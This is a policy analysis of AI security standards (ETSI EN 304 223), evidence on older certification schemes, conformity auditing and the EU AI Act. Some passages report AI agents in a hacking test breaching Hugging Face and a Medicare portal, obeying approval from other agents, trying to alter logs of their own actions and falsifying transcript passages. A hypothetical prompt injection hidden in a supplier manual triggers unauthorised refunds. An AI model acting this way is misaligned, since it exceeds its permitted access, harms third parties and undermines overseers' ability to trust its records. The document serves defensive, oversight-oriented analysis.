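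The assumption comes from a common distinction between security and safety. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that security protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, while safety protects outsiders from the AI system. They focus on security and treat the OpenAI case, along with an earlier set of incidents at Anthropic, as a different kind of incident that could use some of the same reporting. The distinction hardly matters to Hugging Face, because an intruder reached its internal datasets and credentials, which is a security incident under any of the definitions in these standards.

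The division also affects who has a duty to whom. Hugging Face and the Australian government were not customers of the systems that attacked them. They might count as affected entities, but the help that EN 304 223 recommends after an incident (5.3.1-3) follows a process agreed in contracts with end-users, and a victim chosen by an agent has no such contract. The standard also doesn't require companies to report incidents, so a company could have stayed silent about the Medicare breach and still conformed.

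The permission rule has a similar gap. Provision 5.1.2-6 limits the permissions that people grant to an AI system on other systems. Nobody granted OpenAI's agent access to the non-public files on the Medicare portal, so there was no excessive permission for an assessor to find. An assessor could more easily question the developer's decision to give the agent internet access, by asking whether research on medical spending needed the live internet or only a saved copy of selected websites. However, the provision doesn't clearly cover access to public websites.

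Even so, several measures guard against both attackers and a company's own agents. Isolating a test environment from the internet keeps attackers out and agents in, and logs are useful whichever of them causes an incident. Much of what OpenAI changed after July would fit under existing headings in EN 304 223: stronger isolation, better collection of security logs, tighter access to model weights, and continuous tests of the barriers. A company that had applied those provisions with its own agents in mind would have been better protected.

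Other changes at OpenAI have no equivalent in the standard. The company is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This addresses two causes of the July attack. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents also accepted orders from one another. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted its approval.

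ETSI could fill part of the gap with little effort by extending the threat analysis to cover what the system could do to others, by mistake or in pursuit of its task. A retailer with a refund assistant could write this in a few lines, but a company testing hundreds of agents that can hack would need a long document, and someone would have to decide whether to run the test at all.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

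Some critics think the AI companies needed no new standard. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, McKinney and Python (2026) argue that the companies behind the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches neglected basic precautions when they tested AI on systems with internet connections. They think long-established practices would probably have prevented the breaches, and that developers discovered most of them so late because of poor monitoring.

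A lot of evidence supports this view. OpenAI's isolated agents could reach a shared internal service that was connected to the internet, although separating dangerous tests from anything connected is an old idea. Staff saw warning signs in May that didn't reach the people who needed them. The Medicare portal was outdated, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform. Most steps in the Binance incident involved deceived employees, infected computers and stolen credentials. A security architect quoted by ITPro found it astounding that a few compromised laptops could lead to so large a transfer, and recommended dividing assets and spreading them out.

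Some of the companies did take ordinary precautions, and these failed. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment. Binance had caught an earlier attack in June, replaced the engineer's device and changed the affected credentials, but its protection software didn't recognise the malware the thieves used in September. Security specialists have long assumed that some flaws will be unknown, so they advise several layers of protection. Unknown flaws therefore explain how the agents got past one barrier better than they explain why there was so little protection behind it.

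EFF's argument is less convincing about what would have changed the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that the rate at which its agents attacked infrastructure in the hacking test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. It also found that an automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. A security team working only from traditional checklists would not have known to add these AI-specific safeguards, and would not have been prepared for hundreds of programs that start cooperating without being told to.

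Conventional cybersecurity could probably have limited the damage in all four events, and might have prevented some of them. This is a stronger argument for applying conventional standards to AI laboratories than for dropping AI standards. It also weakens any company's claim that conformity with EN 304 223 proves it is secure, because the standard leaves most of conventional cybersecurity to other documents.

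### What better reports would contain

Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a list of 17 items that a report of an attack on an AI agent should contain, based on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry. An agent reaches its goal through many steps, so a report that gives only the first prompt and the final result can leave out the step where things went wrong.

Several items come in pairs, one recording what the agent was able to do and the other recording what it did. The table applies some of the items to the fraud against the retailer's assistant, in which a supplier's manual contained a hidden instruction to approve refunds.

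| Item in the proposed report | What the retailer would record |
|---|---|
| Available tools | Looking up documents and orders; refunding up to €50 |
| Tools used | 200 refunds, with the amount and time of each |
| Autonomy by design | Staff approve refunds above €50 |
| Autonomy in practice | Nobody reviewed any of the 200 refunds |
| Origin of outside data | The supplier's manual, its version and who added it |
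| Chain of delegation | Which customer account started each request |

An investigator could tell from such a report whether the retailer had set the limit too high or the assistant had bypassed it. The logging requirement in EN 304 223 doesn't specify these details, so a company could meet it and still be unable to complete the report.

More detail also brings risks. The list includes every message between the agent and its user, while ETSI's guide recommends times and session identifiers over full conversations to protect privacy. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a competitor to disclose secrets in its report. They suggest keeping detailed evidence separate from what a company publishes, and using broad categories in public reports so that readers can't easily identify the victim.

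The logs may also be unreliable. METR found that agents in the July attack had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want companies to store the evidence in tamper-resistant form. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also end before anyone notices an attack that builds up slowly.

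Whether companies report incidents depends on the rules and on what happens to those that report. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm such as injury or property damage. An attack that compromises an agent without causing such harm falls outside that duty, even if other companies could learn a lot from it. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as a better model because it combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes names and avoids punishing people for reporting. However, AI companies might reveal trade secrets to competitors by reporting an incident, which is not usually a risk when a pilot reports a near miss.

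METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious cases in which agents misbehave. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the researchers should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower ones that would let researchers publish basic facts sooner.

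Of everything in these proposals, the question about active safeguards comes closest to what an evaluation of standards needs. None of the 17 items in the list by Pustozerova and colleagues records whether the organisation followed a standard. A few more lines could record the name and edition of the standard, the date of the last assessment and the provisions the organisation had not met. Researchers would still need to know how many similar organisations followed the same standard without having an incident, and that figure could come only from a survey, an insurer or a certification body.

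## Statistical studies of older security standards

EN 304 223 and the UK Code it came from are too recent to have the years of incident data needed to test their effect. Some conventional cybersecurity standards have such data. Governments, insurers and researchers have compared organisations that hold a security certificate, or use a particular measure, with organisations that don't. The problems they ran into would also affect a study of an AI standard.

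### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The UK government launched the Cyber Essentials certificate in June 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, malware protection and security updates. An organisation assesses itself, its board signs off the answers, and an outside body reviews them. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

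The most quoted evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), written for the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), reports that certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. In an October 2024 speech, published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cybersecurity minister cited a later figure of 92 per cent to argue that the government could now prove the scheme works. A UK government press release from 2026 also gives 92 per cent for the previous year and describes the figure as "proving it works".

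Insurance claims are a good outcome measure because a claim usually means that someone lost money. Comparing holders of the same policy also helps, since they have the same cover. But DSIT doesn't give the number of claims or policyholders behind the 80 per cent figure, and if there were few claims, one or two more could change it noticeably. For example, if certified organisations made two claims in a year when they would have made 25 at the others' rate, the reduction would be 92 per cent. With two more claims, it would be 84 per cent.

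A bigger problem is that certified organisations may differ from the others in ways that have nothing to do with the certificate.

### Who seeks a certificate

In an invented example, half of 1,000 firms are careful and half are careless. In a year, 4 per cent of the careful firms and 16 per cent of the careless ones suffer a breach. A security certificate has no effect on breaches, but 80 per cent of the careful firms get one, compared with 20 per cent of the careless firms.

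| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400 firms, 16 breaches | 100 firms, 4 breaches |
| Careless firms | 100 firms, 16 breaches | 400 firms, 64 breaches |
| All firms | 500 firms, 32 breaches (6.4%) | 500 firms, 68 breaches (13.6%) |

The certified firms have 53 per cent fewer breaches, even though the certificate is worthless. Statisticians call this selection bias.

Selection would have to be much stronger than this to explain a difference of 92 per cent by itself. A difference that large means uncertified organisations claim 12.5 times as often as certified ones (1 ÷ 0.08). If certification had no effect, this gap could arise only if some organisations were at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as others for unrelated reasons, and those less likely to claim held nearly all the certificates. Organisations of very different sizes might differ that much. But if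 the 92 per cent is based on a reasonable number of claims, the measures probably explain some of it.

DSIT's survey shows signs of selection. Certificate holders rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate, and thought it highly likely that they would have taken the five measures anyway. But 35 per cent of holders said they first got the certificate mainly because government contracts required it. Caution was therefore not their main reason for applying, although firms that bid for government work may also differ from other firms.

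St James's Place, a British wealth manager, requires the firms in its partnership network to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. It reports about 80 per cent fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. Because careless firms couldn't opt out, this is better evidence than a comparison of firms that volunteered. But IASME runs the scheme, and its summary doesn't compare these firms with similar ones outside the network. Incidents may have fallen partly for other reasons, such as new software or fewer attacks that year.

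Selection can also work the other way, because firms with something to hide have a reason to want a certificate. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied the privacy seals that websites display to reassure visitors. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, entered a new email address in each form to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads to check for spyware.

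Edelman examined more than 500,000 leading websites. In his summary of the work, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he reports that 5.4 per cent of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. The difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were modestly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

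Edelman derives a simple condition for when a seal should make a visitor trust a site more:

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

Trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to have the seal. A certificate can fail this test even if its rules are demanding, because the result also depends on who applies.

In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman. In the example above, the certificate could halve the breach rate of every firm that held it and still look slightly harmful. If 80 per cent of the careless firms and 20 per cent of the careful ones held it, the certified firms would have 34 breaches (6.8 per cent) and the others 32 (6.4 per cent).

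Edelman's study has two main weaknesses. SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules, which a site could follow while still sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman was also on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he discloses.

An organisation's past incidents can similarly mislead researchers. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same businesses and charities repeatedly. Organisations that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials measures by the next interview. Of these organisations, 57 per cent reported another incident with consequences, compared with 16 per cent of those that had reported no incident the first time. Researchers who looked only at the second interview might therefore find more incidents among organisations with the measures, because past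 victims had adopted them.

The survey relies on self-reported data, but the problem is not limited to such data. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, also shows that simple statistical comparisons can give spurious results about security. An unadjusted difference between certified and uncertified firms can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

### What the five measures would stop

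Checking the measures against known flaws avoids selection bias, because it doesn't require a comparison of firms. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues funded by the UK government, did this for Cyber Essentials. The researchers chose 200 flaws at random from 10,488 in the CVE catalogue and studied four small and medium-sized businesses, including a hotel and a web developer. They reviewed each firm's network and settings and interviewed staff, but didn't carry out any attacks. Two researchers then judged independently whether the five measures would deal with each flaw.

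Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one of the businesses. The researchers judged that the measures would fully deal with 95 of these (69.3 per cent), partly deal with 40 (29.2 per cent) and do nothing about two. Nearly all of the 40 would leave the business exposed until the manufacturer released an update.

DSIT's evaluation cites an earlier report on this research for the claim that the measures mitigate 99 per cent of flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet. That figure evidently includes flaws that the measures only partly mitigate, so a small business that read it could easily expect more protection than the researchers found.

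Such and colleagues assumed that businesses would follow the rules almost perfectly, including installing every update on time. They also left out phishing, dishonest employees and targeted attacks. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, add that real attackers don't choose flaws at random. Attackers only ever exploit about 5 per cent of known flaws, which would be about seven of the 137 in Such and colleagues' study. That study can't show how well the measures work against those seven.

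For DSIT's evaluation, the consultancy Pye Tait instead asked organisations for their opinions. Between October and December 2023, it surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. Of the certificate holders, 82 per cent were confident that the measures had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were similarly confident about their own security, and the evaluators suspected that many were overconfident.

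The evaluators didn't try to measure the certificate's effect on successful attacks, reasoning that an organisation may seldom or never suffer one and that victims may not want to disclose it. They also couldn't match the two groups in detail, and certification bodies sent the survey link to their own customers. The evaluation therefore helps explain why organisations get the certificate and what they think of it, but provides little evidence on whether it prevents attacks.

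The survey included 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, a broad international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 per cent said they met only some of the five basic measures. The sample is small, but it suggests that an organisation can conform to a broad standard and still lack some simple protections, which matters for longer standards such as EN 304 223.

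The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of the more than five million eligible organisations held the certificate in February 2024. If every organisation faced the same risk, even a certificate that prevented 92 per cent of incidents among its holders would have reduced the national total by less than 1 per cent. The reduction could be greater if large businesses have more incidents, because about 31 per cent of them were certified. A researcher at RUSI, a British defence think tank, told The Record that the low take-up made it hard to know whether the scheme was value for money.

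### Certificates for shops that don't comply

A study of certified firms can also give wrong results if some of those firms don't meet the standard. PCI DSS, the payment-card standard whose text Stevens and colleagues audited, applies to every business that handles card payments. Most online shops are too small to need an on-site audit, so they fill in a questionnaire and, every three months, pass a remote security scan.

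Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested those scans on an online shop they built with 35 planted faults, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle find. They had six commercial services, priced from about $240 to $2,995 a year, scan the shop. After each scan, they fixed only what the service told them to fix and ordered another, until the shop passed.

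| Scanning service | Approved by the card industry | Faults found in first scan | Faults left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 2 | Yes | 21 of 29 | 7 |
| Service 5 | Yes | 16 of 29 | 15 |
| Services 1 and 4, which share a scanner | Yes | 17 of 29 | 18 |
| Service 6 | No | 16 of 29 | 20 |
| Service 3 | No | 7 of 29 | 25 |

All six services passed a shop with serious faults. None noticed that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption, or that a flaw in the login forms would let an attacker send commands to the database. Some detected that the database was open to the internet, which should have meant an automatic fail, but passed the shop anyway.

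The researchers then checked 1,203 real shopping websites with a gentler scanner of their own and found that 86 per cent had at least one fault that should have made them fail.

Rahaman and colleagues chose the six services partly by price and reputation, so the results may not be typical of the 97 companies that the card industry had approved. They also measured faults rather than breaches, so their study can't show whether shops that really comply suffer fewer attacks. It does show why comparing shops by certificate could understate the benefit of compliance. If real compliance cut a shop's yearly risk of a breach from 10 to 5 per cent, but only half the certified shops complied, the certified shops would have an average risk of 7.5 per cent. A researcher comparing them with uncertified shops would find a 25 per cent reduction, even though compliance halves the risk.

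Famous breaches are ambiguous in the same way. Rahaman and colleagues mention the retailer Target, which lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013 although it had passed a compliance assessment. The standard may have been too weak, or the assessment may have missed something.

This way of testing assessors would work for AI as well. Researchers could build a support assistant with known weaknesses, such as access to customer accounts it doesn't need, and see which assessors find them.

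### Hospitals that buy security without using it

An organisation can adopt every measure a standard requires and still benefit little. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied this in more than 5,000 US hospitals, using records of 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They distinguished symbolic adoption, in which a hospital adopts security measures mainly for appearances, from substantive adoption, in which it makes security part of its work. The University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018) compares symbolic adopters to people who buy a burglar alarm for the sticker and never turn it on.

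Hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* adds that hospitals that adopted the systems symbolically failed to prevent breaches with them, while those that adopted them substantively benefited only after some time.

The symbolic adopters had fewer breaches than the hospitals that took security more seriously, although serious adoption helped in the long run. The more serious hospitals may have noticed breaches that others would miss, or they may have become serious because attackers were already targeting them. They may also have needed time to learn to use new systems. If better detection explains the difference, some of the symbolic adopters were less secure than the figures suggest.

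The study's large sample and nine years of data make it stronger than the Cyber Essentials survey. Its main weakness is that the researchers used a statistical model to estimate which of the two groups each hospital belonged to, partly from traits such as age and size, instead of inspecting how its staff worked.

The same distinction applies to the retailer with the refund assistant, which has adopted logging only symbolically if nobody reads the logs it stores. A survey that asked only whether companies keep logs would group it with a company that checks its logs every morning.

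### Which measures go with fewer incidents

A certificate combines several measures, so it can't show which of them matter. Woods and Seymour looked for studies of individual measures. They included only those that covered real organisations facing real attackers and recorded an outcome that matters to the organisation, such as an insurance claim. They found 18 studies, including 11 from industry, and extracted 128 results.

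Reducing the attack surface and installing security updates quickly stood out across the studies. The most effective measure was reducing the attack surface, which means giving attackers fewer things to attack, for example by closing unused network connections. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that did this were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim than those that didn't. Organisations that restricted powerful accounts, the next-best measure in that data, were 2.92 times less likely to claim. On security updates, the insurer Coalition found that customers with one unfixed critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to claim.

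Results for multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, were harder to interpret. In a Microsoft study of individual accounts, it cut the risk of a break-in by 99 per cent. But among the 11 measures in Marsh's data on whole organisations, it had the weakest link with fewer claims (1.44). Organisations may leave some accounts unprotected, and one can be enough for an attacker. Marsh's large clients may also face more skilled attackers.

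Selection bias also seems to affect a result about a single measure, multi-factor authentication. Among victims of ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, 69 per cent of those with multi-factor authentication paid, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. A second login step doesn't help restore locked files, so the organisations that had one were probably better run in other ways. The same could be true of organisations with any other measure.

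The results for backups support the idea that having a security measure isn't enough. Ransomware victims that had backups were no less likely to pay than those without them. Of the victims that were able to recover, 65 per cent paid, compared with 84 per cent of the rest. It is almost true by definition that victims able to recover pay less often, but the result suggests that an assessor should ask an organisation to restore a file, not just check that it has a backup.

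Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation carries out a security measure matters more than whether the measure is in place, and most of their evidence fits this. They also argue that rules requiring specific measures are unlikely to reduce risk. This is less well supported, because most of the studies compared organisations at a single point in time and so didn't test what happens when a government makes a measure compulsory.

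One of their own sources, a survey of Israeli firms, points the other way. In it, 80 per cent of firms without a set of six easy measures, such as strong passwords, up-to-date software and encryption, reported an attack in the past year, against 42 per cent of those with them. The answers were self-reported and the firms chose their own measures, so the effect may be exaggerated, but the difference is still large for a short list that most companies could follow.

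Few of the review's studies were designed to show cause and effect. Several used external scans, which can't detect what happens inside an organisation, and industry reports often left out details of their methods. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, whose data they use. They point out that the top two measures are routine work that any IT team can do, which makes it less likely that commercial interests shaped the ranking.

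### Taking away the choice

Selection bias is much less of a problem when a standard is mandatory. The consumer-device standard EN 303 645 was developed in a way that could lead to mandatory compliance, and AI security has so far followed the same path. The UK government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for internet-connected devices in October 2018. ETSI published a specification based on it in 2019 and the European standard in June 2020. The AI code has 13 principles and went through the same two steps in 11 months instead of 20.

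Since April 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has obliged device manufacturers to meet three requirements based on the list. They may not use universal default passwords, they must publish a contact for reports of security flaws, and they must state how long the product will receive security updates. An inspector can check the last two by reading a website and the first by testing a few devices.

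When a rule is compulsory from a set date, researchers could compare how often attackers take over devices made before and after that date, and careless manufacturers couldn't avoid the comparison by staying out of the scheme. It would still be hard to isolate the law's effect, because attackers' methods change from year to year and older devices have more known flaws whatever the law requires. Devices sold in other countries would make a poor comparison group, because manufacturers sell the same products in many countries.

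The history of EN 303 645 is better evidence of how a voluntary standard can become law than of how the standard affects incident rates. It also suggests that governments may start with a few easily checked requirements if they make parts of the AI standard compulsory.

Assigning certification at random would be better still. IASME reports that a funded programme helped 311 small organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus free of charge. If a programme like this has more applicants than places, the organisers can choose among them at random and then compare incidents at the organisations that got a place with incidents at those that didn't. Careful and careless applicants would be equally likely to get a place, so a difference in incidents would probably be due to certification.

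Such a trial would have to be large, however. If 10 per cent of small organisations had a serious incident each year and the certificate halved the risk, two groups of 311 would have about 31 and 16 incidents, a detectable difference. If only 1 per cent did, the groups would have about three and two incidents, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### What carries over to AI

AI systems run on ordinary computers, so the evidence on conventional security measures applies directly to much of what AI companies need to protect. Some of the better-supported measures have counterparts in EN 304 223. The figures below come from the meta-review and show associations, which may partly reflect how well organisations are run rather than the effect of the measures.

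| Measure | Result in older studies | Closest provisions in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the attack surface | 5.58 times less likely to make a claim | Minimum permissions (5.1.2-6, required) |
| Prompt security updates | 33% more likely to claim with an unfixed critical flaw | Security updates (5.4.1-1, required, but with no deadline) |
| Logging and monitoring | Fourth most effective of 11 measures | Logging (5.4.2-1, required); log analysis (5.4.2-2, recommended) |
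| Preparing and testing an incident plan | Third-largest reduction in the cost of a breach, out of 26 factors | Incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5, required) |

The table adds to the case for requiring log analysis and supports a deadline for security updates. Cafcass, a public body that advises English family courts and one of DSIT's case studies, now installs these updates within 14 days of their release. An assessor can check this by comparing the release and installation dates.

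Short lists probably suit AI for the same reasons that they suit small businesses. A shop with an AI assistant is more likely to carry out five specific measures properly than 72 provisions, and researchers could more easily check whether it had. The five measures might be limiting what the assistant can do, capping its total daily refunds, checking new documents for hidden text, reviewing refunds weekly, and knowing how to switch the assistant off. Researchers could test this list, but nobody has done so yet.

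The evidence on updates is less likely to carry over to AI. Conventional security assumes that most flaws have a fix, and Such and colleagues found that the five measures could at least partly address all but two of 137 flaws. Alhajjar and colleagues found that developers can only partly patch many kinds of weakness in AI. If the retailer installs a new version of its model within a day, the model may become harder to manipulate with a hidden instruction, but the update will not remove the weakness. A study that counted quick updates as a sign of good AI security might therefore find a much smaller effect than insurers have found for ordinary software.

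Limiting an AI agent's permissions works even where a weakness has no fix, so the older evidence gives more reason to expect results from these limits than from updates to the model. But they can sacrifice more usefulness than reducing the attack surface of an ordinary network does. A company loses nothing by switching off an unused connection, but it often uses an AI agent because the agent can access email or payments.

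## How compliance is checked, and what case reports show

Researchers would need a reliable way to tell which companies follow EN 304 223 before comparing them with companies that don't. Buyers who ask suppliers to conform would need one too. A conformity assessment is meant to provide this, but most of the standard's requirements come without a test, so the assessor has to rely heavily on interpretation.

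### From a requirement to a verdict

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes an ordinary audit, based on ISO 19011, an international guide to auditing. The auditor identifies the requirements, plans the work around the main risks, and gathers evidence from interviews, observation and documents. They then judge the evidence, write a report, and later check that the organisation has fixed any faults.

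To check the rule on minimum permissions (5.1.2-6), for example, an assessor visiting the retailer has to decide what its support assistant needs to do, and so how large a refund it should be able to pay. An assessor who only reads the list of permissions could write "conforms" in the report, and so could one who also checks the payment system.

The verdict can come from three places:

| Route | Who decides | What a customer gets |
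|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company itself | The company's word, plus any records it shares |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor | The auditor's opinion of the evidence |
| Certification | A certification body, ideally one that an accreditation body has checked | A certificate, which the certification body can withdraw |

Self-declaration is cheap and may be all that a shop with one AI assistant can afford. Outside auditors have less reason to overlook faults, but the company they audit usually pays them and can choose a more lenient auditor the next year. Outside assessors can still pass a faulty system, as the scanning services did with the online shop that was made faulty on purpose.

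Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against. The commitment is voluntary, and its value will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they publish any of it.

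TS 104 216 is supposed to set out how to assess compliance with EN 304 223, but ETSI was still developing it in January 2026. Wired-Gov reported at the time that the UK would soon update its Code to match the European Standard, so one method might eventually cover both. The hardest part of writing that method will be deciding what counts as a pass when a requirement uses words such as "withstand", "proportionate" and "regularly". If ETSI only lists the documents an assessor should ask for, two competent assessors could still reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

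### Auditing continuously

An audit can also go out of date quickly. The model company might release a new version the week after an assessor has tested the retailer's assistant. ETSI (2026) gives this kind of change as the reason for TS 104 008, a January 2026 specification for automated, continuous audits of AI systems. It covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, and an organisation can use it with any set of requirements that it can turn into measurements. It works as follows:

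1. **Scoping.** The organisation collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. Where they conflict, law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and company policy.
2. **Operationalisation.** It turns those requirements into things that software can measure, and sets a threshold for each.
3. **Gathering evidence.** Software collects material such as logs, test results and data samples.
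4. **Analysis.** Software compares the measurements with the thresholds and records any failures.
5. **Reporting.** The organisation updates the system's conformity status, with links to the evidence.
6. **Follow-up.** Staff correct the faults, and the next round of measurements shows whether the corrections worked.

A new round can start on a schedule, after an update, or after a warning sign such as a security anomaly or a drop in performance.

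Most of the judgement goes into operationalisation. For the retailer, one line of reasoning might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Stage of the reasoning | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Quality dimension | Cybersecurity |
| Risk | A hidden instruction in a document makes the assistant pay a refund |
| Requirement | The assistant pays in no more than 2 per cent of tests |
| Metric | Successful attacks as a percentage of attempts |
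| Measurement | 500 planted documents in a copy of the system, every week and after every model update |

The retailer has to justify the 2 per cent threshold based on how it uses the assistant. It also has to specify how often it tests, state how long it keeps the results, and identify the sources of uncertainty. Identifying uncertainty is useful because the assistant can pass even if its true rate is above the threshold. If it pays five refunds in 500 tests, for example, the measured rate is 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 per cent.

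A company that applied this method to EN 304 223 would fill several of the gaps in the standard. It would have a pass mark and a reason for it, a history of results, a named person responsible for each system's risks, and software reading at least some of its logs.

The company being assessed chooses the scope, metrics and thresholds. If it assesses itself, it also reviews the results and issues the verdict. An outside auditor has to verify or accept the company's choices only "where applicable". If the company decides to accept a risk instead of reducing it, ETSI excludes that risk from the assessment. A retailer that accepted the risk of hidden instructions could therefore have a clean compliance record even if it lost money to them every week.

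Automation also favours tests that software can repeat, but attackers change their methods. In the *BrowseSafe++* experiments, defences did much worse once the attackers adapted. The retailer would need to keep replacing its 500 documents, or its weekly score would mostly measure how well the assistant resists old attacks.

The specification's most ambitious idea is a "living certificate", which the certification body's computers could renew or revoke automatically as they read the company's incoming evidence. The company would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly. This would catch a company whose results got worse between annual visits, but not one that supplied false evidence. Some of the evidence would come from the AI system itself, and in the July attack on Hugging Face, agents looked for ways to alter the records of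 their own actions.

The method could help the retailer assess suppliers, since its software could query the model company's assessment results directly and include them in the retailer's own assessment. The retailer would still depend on the scope and thresholds the model company chose.

Few small firms could meet ETSI's requirements for continuous assessment. Before starting, an organisation needs monitoring infrastructure, staff who can turn legal text into metrics, and an AI literacy programme. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not explicitly require continuous assessment, but expects future harmonised standards to do so.

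### What the AI Act adds

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit their weaknesses. Providers must document the system, run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity and monitor the system once it is in use.

A harmonised standard would make the security part of this easier to prove, because following it creates a presumption of conformity. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that a regulator then treats a product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission puts this more strongly in a reply that the European Ombudsman published, describing manufacturers who rely on such standards as "automatically deemed compliant". On either description, a gap in a harmonised standard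 matters more than one in EN 304 223, because a regulator who thinks a conforming system is insecure has to show that it is.

The presumption covers only the part of the law that the standard addresses. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to get this status under the AI Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the standard creates a presumption for Article 17 alone. A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to prove by other means that its system meets Article 15(5).

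The draft meant for that purpose is prEN 18282, the CEN/CENELEC text organised by type of attack. Its public enquiry, or comment period, ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists both the finished EN 18286 and this draft, which it marks as still under development. The draft creates no presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC finish it and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

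CEN and CENELEC have allowed themselves to publish late AI standards without a formal vote if the enquiry goes well, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. They then defer comments from the enquiry to the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, a provider could get legal credit for following a text whose faults reviewers had already pointed out. That may still be better than having no standard, provided the second version follows soon.

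This also makes it more important to know who wrote the text and why. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for the standards bodies to work more openly.

The standards are very late. The Commission had been working with the standards bodies since April 2021, according to its research centre, the JRC, and made a formal request in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the duties themselves:

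| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* gives a second reason: several countries were behind in naming their regulators and the bodies that do outside assessments. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, six days before the first group of duties would have applied.

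The delay gives companies time to prepare using a finished standard. It also means there will be no enforcement records under Article 15(5) before December 2027, and companies have less reason to spend money on compliance until then. For general-purpose models, European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. Developers can point to the EU's code of practice, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

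### How many companies are ready

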